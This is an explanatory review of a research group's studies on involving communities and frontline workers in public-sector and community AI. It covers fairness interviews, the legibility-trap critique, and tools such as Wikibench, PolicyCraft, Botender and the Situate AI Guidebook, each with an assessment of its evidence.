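Kuo, Holstein and Zhu returned to homelessness services in 2024 with Tang, Zhi and colleagues, in *AI Failure Cards*. The cards describe possible failures, such as a wrong decision on whether someone qualifies for help, and people explain how these might arise in their daily work. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CommunityAI* project page, social workers and affected people also use the cards to propose their own ways of limiting the harm. The comics had mostly served to collect criticisms for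 the county to act on, whereas the cards also cover what people can do themselves if the county doesn't act.

### What officials say stops them

By this stage the group had made many suggestions for agencies but had seen little sign that agencies wanted them. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), the team turned to the people who make the decisions. "Studying up" is the anthropologist Laura Nader's term for research on the powerful. The team found 19 US agencies that had used or considered AI, and three agreed to take part. The 16 participants were six agency leaders, six research and development staff, two frontline managers and two frontline workers. In 90-minute sessions, the participants described past decisions and then listed what ought to guide future ones.

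Many leaders thought frontline workers distrusted AI because they misunderstood it or feared for their jobs, so the leaders tried to convince them of its value. The workers had more practical worries. One had heard that a new tool only required staff to "push a button", when someone would have to enter the data consistently for it to work. Agencies mostly consulted frontline workers at the pilot stage, after choosing what the model would predict. Even then, one said, colleagues ran the tool without really assessing it, perhaps because they were short of time, unsure what feedback the developers wanted, or afraid of insulting them.

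Officials gave different reasons for not involving residents. Some did not know whom to invite, how to pay them, or how to hold meetings outside office hours. A manager doubted that people without technical knowledge could follow the discussion. A research and development worker said that letting residents help shape a model "still feels a little foreign" in government. These obstacles can be overcome, since one agency already took advice on ethics from a committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care.

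Agencies that buy AI have less to share with residents. One city noticed that a tool for assessing roads favoured wealthy neighbourhoods, but the company refused to explain the scores because the method was proprietary. Officials feared that stricter contracts would drive companies to other customers. They also found federal guidance unrealistic because it often assumed specialist staff they did not have.

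One agency built a model for screening reports about children but never used it, because a director objected. She belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent, and she thought the model would have counted against her own family. The manager who told the story believed the model would have rated her low risk. Her position let her stop the model, a power no parent in the workshops had.

Kawakami and colleagues think the three agencies were probably more advanced than most, so others may face greater obstacles. The contacts at each agency also influenced who took part, and officials may have been reluctant to criticise their employers. When an official blames a lack of money or guidance, the interviews cannot show whether more of either would change anything.

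### How much weight small samples can bear

In all four studies, the researchers chose people for their experience or position rather than at random. This is a sensible way to look for reasons and overlooked harms. If one worker explains that not going to hospital can be a sign of worse health, the developers have a problem to investigate, even if few others mention it.

Small interview and workshop studies are a poor way to find out how common a view is. Eight of 12 people supported equalised odds, but even with a random sample, true support could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. The participants were not randomly sampled, so the real uncertainty is greater. The same caution applies to the 19 of 32 workshop participants who doubted predictive models. An agency that wanted to know what most affected families think would need a representative survey, preferably with questions based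 on what these participants said.

### The "legibility trap"

Better samples would not help if agencies ignore the answers. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that agencies are likely to do so because of how they record participation. An agency has to account for its work on paper, so it decides beforehand what to record, such as attendance, the number of meetings and comments sorted by theme. A suggestion about data security fits these categories, but a demand not to use the system, or testimony that the agency itself is doing harm, does not and is left out of the record. They call this the legibility trap and think it occurs even when officials are sincere.

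Pandey and Saxena base their argument on a close reading of 22 documents from three cases: the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, facial recognition by the Detroit police, and Oakland's law on police surveillance technology. In its published answers to common questions, Allegheny County calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings about the project. But the stakeholders listed in an evaluation for the county are staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which affected families appear as participants, or in which officials respond to the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger.

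Oakland did better. Its city council must consider an independent commission's advice and find that the benefits outweigh the costs before it approves surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena credit four conditions: a power of refusal written into law beforehand, a body outside the agency, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly review. Even so, a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents from the commission.

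The documents are good evidence of what officials chose to write down, but weaker evidence that record-keeping is why participation changes so little. Something missing from a report may still have come up at a meeting, and officials may reject a demand they recorded accurately. In Detroit, an activist told the council that police were using a racially biased technology against Black residents, and a radio station reported her words, but the council extended the contract anyway. She seems to have failed because she lacked votes, not because official forms had no category for her objection. The director who stopped the child welfare model had the power to do so, and residents of St. Paul used public protest to end the plan to predict delinquency. These cases fit the claim that people need authority independent of the agency, but the theory about documents isn't needed to explain them.

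Pandey and Saxena cite the group's housing study and child welfare workshops as evidence of objections that agencies have no way to take in, and its interviews with officials as evidence that agencies are reluctant to share power. They also see a parallel in Kawakami and her co-authors' argument that employers and developers overlook workers' expertise. They make two small errors that don't affect their argument. They wrongly attribute the "foreign" remark to a director, and they quote the group's original figures for the racial gaps of the Allegheny tool and its users instead of the corrected ones.

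Of the group's studies, the fairness interviews are the most open to this criticism, because a developer can use the answers to their set questions and ranked pairs without reconsidering the model. The workshops avoid this problem because Stapleton and colleagues recorded refusal and endorsed it. But they concede that agencies had no reason to listen to them, and that researchers who work with an agency may have more influence but less freedom in what they ask. They also mention laws like Oakland's that would require elected representatives to approve predictive models, a remedy close to the one Pandey and Saxena favour.

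Kawakami and colleagues trust agencies more. They recommend training for managers, public funding, and case studies to persuade leaders that participation is worthwhile. Pandey and Saxena reply in effect that better methods cannot help while the agency alone decides what counts as input. They say their argument would be refuted by a single deployed public-sector system that a co-design process made accountable to residents without outside legal authority. They found none in the research they reviewed, and none of these four studies describes one.

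## Tools built with communities and public agencies

Zhu's group learned from interviews and workshops what people object to in an AI system, but someone still has to turn those objections into something developers can test or build. The group has since made software that lets online communities do much of that work themselves, and has written questions for public agencies to discuss before a project starts.

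### Test data from the people who use the model

Developers usually measure a model's performance by comparing its output with examples that people have already labelled. The result can mislead if the labellers come from outside the community that will use the model. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) mentions datasets in which paid online workers labelled harmless phrases in African American English as toxic. A moderation model that removes these phrases appears correct when tested on such data, and a community whose members write that way would discover the mistakes only after installing it.

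Wikibench lets Wikipedia's editors curate a dataset together, choosing the examples as well as labelling them. An earlier system, Wikilabels, ran on a separate website and gave each edit to a single volunteer to label. In preparatory interviews, one of eight Wikipedians recommended collecting judgements during people's normal work, which would be "like sticking a waterwheel in a river". Many volunteers already patrol new edits for vandalism, so Kuo and colleagues added a small panel to the page those volunteers use.

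One edit in the field study added links to an article that already had too many. The system handles such an edit in four steps:

1. A patroller who comes across the edit adds it to the dataset by labelling it in the panel.
2. The patroller records whether the edit damages the article and whether its author meant well, and can mark either judgement as uncertain. This first label also becomes the shared label. Others then add labels of their own, and in this case two participants disagreed about the damage.
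3. A public list of all the edits can be sorted by disagreement, and four more participants found the edit there. One thought the extra links made the text harder to read. Another agreed that there were too many but didn't think that counted as damage. They discussed it on a page attached to the edit.
4. Anyone can change the shared label, as with the text of a Wikipedia article. The software doesn't set it by majority vote, because Wikipedians expect to settle disputes by discussion. Everyone's individual label stays visible beside it.

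Keeping the individual labels lets an evaluator distinguish an edit that people confidently disagree about from one that nobody is sure about. In this case, the argument also revealed a vague definition, which participants rewrote to count edits that make an article neither better nor worse as "not damaging".

Twelve Wikipedians used the system for a week and collected 757 edits. Each had agreed to provide at least ten labels and take part in three discussions a day for five days, and half provided more than three times the required number of labels. Seventy-nine percent of the edits added while everyone was active received labels from at least two people.

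To check the quality of the shared labels, the participants also labelled 90 edits already labelled in Wikilabels. Wikibench and Wikilabels gave different results for 33 of them. Five other Wikipedians then discussed those 33 without seeing the earlier labels, and their conclusions tended to match Wikibench's. This is encouraging, though the sample is small. For the other 57 edits, a single Wikilabels volunteer had reached the same answer as the group, so a community short of time might discuss only the difficult cases.

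Kuo and colleagues then used the dataset to compare two models that detect bad edits. ORES, the subject of the group's 2020 interviews, was trained on volunteers' judgements of damage. Its intended replacement, Revert-Risk, was trained on which edits other editors had undone. Revert-Risk's developers had tested both models on past reversals and found Revert-Risk better. On the Wikibench data, ORES did better, with a 0.84 chance of scoring a randomly chosen damaging edit higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 0.79 for Revert-Risk. Reversals can mislead because editors undo edits for many reasons. In one case, Revert-Risk correctly flagged an edit as likely to be reversed, but the edit was made to fight vandalism and the vandal had reversed it.

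The comparison is good evidence that the choice of test data can change which model looks better, but weaker evidence that Wikipedia should keep ORES. ORES had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of label that the test used. Its creator, Aaron Halfaker, is also a co-author of the paper. The participants noticed that bad edits were overrepresented in the data. They warned in a statement that the data were not a representative sample and should not be used on Wikipedia outside the project without a strong consensus.

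### When a community has no agreed standard

In a project that began in 2019, editors of the Dutch Wikipedia wanted a model that would rate the quality of articles. The editors in the Wikibench study could start from established ideas about vandalism, but the Dutch editors had names only for the best and worst articles and had been discussing the levels in between since 2004. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the editors worked out the scale and the model together.

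The developers began with a deliberately rough scale of five classes, from A (best) to E (worst). Class C, the middle one, was defined only by article length. They trained a model on the scale and posted 100 of its ratings for comment. Editors pointed out that an article of the right length could still be badly written or lack sources, and they revised the scale. Three editors then each labelled the same 100 new articles and disagreed on 56.

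The disagreement turned out to be partly about a rule requiring at least one source for every article above the lowest class. Some editors had applied it strictly, even to older articles that gave their sources in an unusual way. After discussing this, the editors required a source only for articles in class C or higher and accepted a wider range of sources.

This is a single case, described by its participants, with no comparison project. But it documents a community changing its own standard, which is more than most of the group's studies can show. It also suggests that a poor early model can be useful, because people who cannot write down a standard in advance may recognise what is wrong with a bad attempt to apply one.

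### From examples to written rules

*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to rules that people have to follow. People arguing about a rule may disagree about what to allow, or they may agree on that but read the wording differently. PolicyCraft separates these two kinds of disagreement by attaching concrete cases to each rule. Users vote on whether a case should be allowed, whatever the rule says, and record whether the current wording would allow it. If the majority vote conflicts with the wording, the software suggests editing the rule. If most users are unsure about the case, it doesn't suggest an edit, because they need to discuss the case first.

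In the trial, students in two university courses wrote the rules for using generative AI. One draft let students brainstorm with AI as long as the ideas ultimately came from them. A student added a case that they thought should be allowed but the draft seemed to forbid. Others agreed, the software displayed its warning, and someone revised the text. The rule eventually won majority support.

In each course, the instructor randomly divided the students into two groups for three days. One group used PolicyCraft. The other used a basic version that let students write, edit and discuss rules but lacked the case features and their AI assistants. At the end, each group voted on its rules. A rule had majority support if votes for it exceeded votes against it by more than half the number of students in the group.

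| | Course 1, basic version | Course 1, PolicyCraft | Course 2, basic version | Course 2, PolicyCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average disagreement | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The last row uses entropy, a measure from information theory. If *p* is the share of votes for a rule and *q* the share against:

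disagreement = −(*p* log₂ *p* + *q* log₂ *q*)

It is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the group splits evenly. A rule with 18 votes for and one against scores about 0.30.

Both groups wrote their own rules, so having a say does not explain the difference. Cases probably helped, since students who used PolicyCraft found it easier to understand why others disagreed. They also based more of their edits on cases someone else had raised (32%, compared with 19%).

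But the effect is less certain than the percentages make it look. Each course had only one group per version, and students in a group influence one another, so there were only two comparisons. In the second course, the groups produced almost the same number of popular rules, eight and seven, but the basic group proposed more that failed. PolicyCraft also required at least one case for every rule put to a vote, which may have discouraged casual proposals.

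Students from outside the courses rated the quality of the popular rules without knowing which version had produced them, and the ratings did not differ significantly between versions. Some liked the detail of the PolicyCraft rules, while others thought there was too much to keep track of. The two instructors, who were co-authors of the paper and had the final say, condensed the students' work into official course rules and asked for further comments.

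### From rules to AI agents

An AI agent also follows written rules, which are instructions to a language model. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) lets members of a chat community write these instructions together. It works on Discord, a platform where groups run their own chat servers. Each task has a trigger, which defines when the agent should act, and an action, which defines what it should do. For example, one group's agent responded to angry messages like an old cowboy calming his horse.

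People who write such instructions tend to think of one situation and overlook others. Botender therefore generates test cases intended to provoke second thoughts:

1. A language model looks for a phrase that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unwanted effects on the community. "Inappropriate language", for example, can mean different things to different members.
2. It invents a message that would expose the problem.
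3. The agent replies to the message under the proposed instructions.
4. Another check discards the case if the reply does not illustrate the problem.
5. The software picks five of the remaining cases to show to users.

Members vote on whether each reply is good or bad and edit the instructions. The software then reruns the saved cases to check whether the edit has broken anything. By default, a change needs three votes in favour before anyone can put it into use.

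Kuo and colleagues first compared these cases with ordinary computer-generated ones. Ninety people recruited online each reviewed one of nine sets of instructions, with five cases of each kind in random order. They gave Botender's cases an average of 4.1 for revealing ways to improve the instructions, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary cases. They also rated people as more likely to disagree about the agent's reply in Botender's cases, with an average of 3.9 compared with 3.2. Most reviewers also preferred Botender's cases as a set. These results show that the generator does what its designers intended, but they do not show whether communities end up with better agents.

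In the second study, 31 people on six Discord servers used Botender for five days. They deployed 69 tasks and saved 800 test cases, 95% of which the software had generated. They said 59% of their edits responded to specific cases. One group hesitated to approve a joke "gaslighting" task after seeing how dismissive its replies were. Thirty of the 31 participants wanted to keep using the software.

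The study of the servers had no comparison group, and its rules account for some of this activity. Participants had to create or edit a proposal every day, and each group had to put at least three tasks into use. The software also required a vote on at least one case before anyone could save an edit. Only a few members of the larger communities took part. On a student organisation's server, six of 429 members did, so the agent there reflected the views of a small committee.

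None of these tools has been tried in a public agency. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that neither Botender nor PolicyCraft can overcome differences in power within a community. People affected by an agency's model, unlike Discord users, usually cannot opt out, so whether the agency should have a model at all matters much more for them.

### Whether the model predicts the right thing

Coston, Kawakami, Zhu, Holstein and Hoda Heidari (2022) approached that problem through validity, the social scientists' term for whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* applies the concept to predictive models and turns common problems into questions for developers and agencies to discuss and answer on the record. Some questions are about whether the prediction task is legitimate, and others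 are about whether the data are suitable for it. According to Zhu, the paper won the best paper award at a 2023 conference on trustworthy machine learning.

The first Allegheny tool shows why the prediction task matters. The county wanted to protect children from harm, but one of the tool's two models predicted whether someone would report the child again. Suppose an agency screens out reports about 100 children. Twenty are later reported again, and eight of those 20 have come to harm. Another four come to harm without anyone reporting it. A model that predicts new reports perfectly would flag the 20, of whom 12 are safe, and would miss four of the 12 children who come to harm. It would still score 100% on an ordinary accuracy test, because the test would check its predictions against new reports rather than harm.

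Better data cannot solve this problem if no one records the harm itself. An agency might then choose a different target or decide not to use a model. Either choice requires judging what matters, and affected people may disagree with developers about that.

Kawakami's 2026 paper is about letting affected people help decide what to measure, which also concerns researchers who study generative AI. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes work with three communities on scoring guides for such images. It identifies two difficulties that agencies would probably face too: getting software to apply a community's guide, and involving people closely while evaluating on a large scale.

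### Questions for agencies to ask first

The same five researchers built a more practical tool for agencies, *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024). They argue that many public-sector AI projects are flawed from the start, and that agencies notice only after spending too much to want to change course. One of their examples is a fraud-detection system that Michigan's unemployment agency used for more than two years before discovering that more than 90% of its accusations were false. Most existing guides to responsible AI are for companies and begin after someone has decided to build a system.

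The team spent eight months designing the guidebook with 32 people from four public agencies and three community advocacy groups. The participants included agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and advocates, some from groups that support parents who have had bad experiences with child welfare agencies. The agencies' experience ranged from being new to AI to having dropped an AI tool after it failed. Participants described how their agencies made decisions about AI, then proposed and revised questions they thought agencies ought to discuss but usually didn't.

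The result is 132 questions on four topics:

- the goals of the proposed system and how staff would use it
- its effects on society and the law that applies to it
- the limits of the data and of what a model can do
- how the organisation would manage it

Participants particularly wanted questions that would reveal disagreements, such as what problem the tool should solve, who counts as "the community" and what a fair decision would be. The guidebook also suggests how to organise the discussion and how to tell whether it has helped. Unlike the group's fairness interviews, it allows for the conclusion that the agency should not build the model.

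The guidebook is a sensible response to what officials had told the group, because it brings frontline workers into the discussion before the agency has chosen what to predict. But its 132 questions are a lot for an agency without specialist staff. Affected people took part in the design mainly through advocates. The guidebook also doesn't give residents or workers the power to stop a project if they dislike the answers.

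There is no sign yet that the guidebook has changed an agency's decision. In 2024, Kawakami and colleagues wrote that their partner agencies planned to explore pilots. A search for the guidebook by name found no agency that reports using it, although pilots can go unpublished. Its website, *Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), describes it as version 1 and a work in progress. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026), a paper on another tool for the early stages of AI design, cites the guidebook.

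### A federal centre for state and local governments

Even a good set of questions is of little use to an agency if nobody there can answer the technical ones. To address this, Kawakami, Holstein and Zhu wrote *A Federal Center of Excellence to Expand State and Local Government Capacity*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists in February 2025. They proposed that the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing and other services for the federal government, expand its AI centre to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

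The centre would employ a few experts from universities, government and non-profit organisations. Each would advise a group of agency staff on current problems, such as choosing a supplier, drafting a contract or planning maintenance. The staff would take what they learned back to their agencies. An online library would collect guides and real contracts, and agencies could exchange advice on a shared platform. The centre would start with a few agencies in its first year and expand if those agencies found it useful.

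Kawakami and colleagues argue that this would cost less than training everyone or hiring experts in every agency. Without federal help, they expect well-funded agencies to adopt AI and poorer ones to fall behind. They also think generative AI makes the need more urgent. An agency that buys a general-purpose model often has to build its own application on top of it, so it takes on much of a developer's responsibility.

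The plan addresses two complaints that officials made in interviews with the group, that federal guidance assumes specialist staff and that companies have more power in negotiations. It does less for public participation. The centre would only advise agencies, which would not need its approval to buy or use anything. Its advisers could encourage agencies to consult residents, but the memo gives residents no formal role in the centre or in agencies' purchasing decisions.
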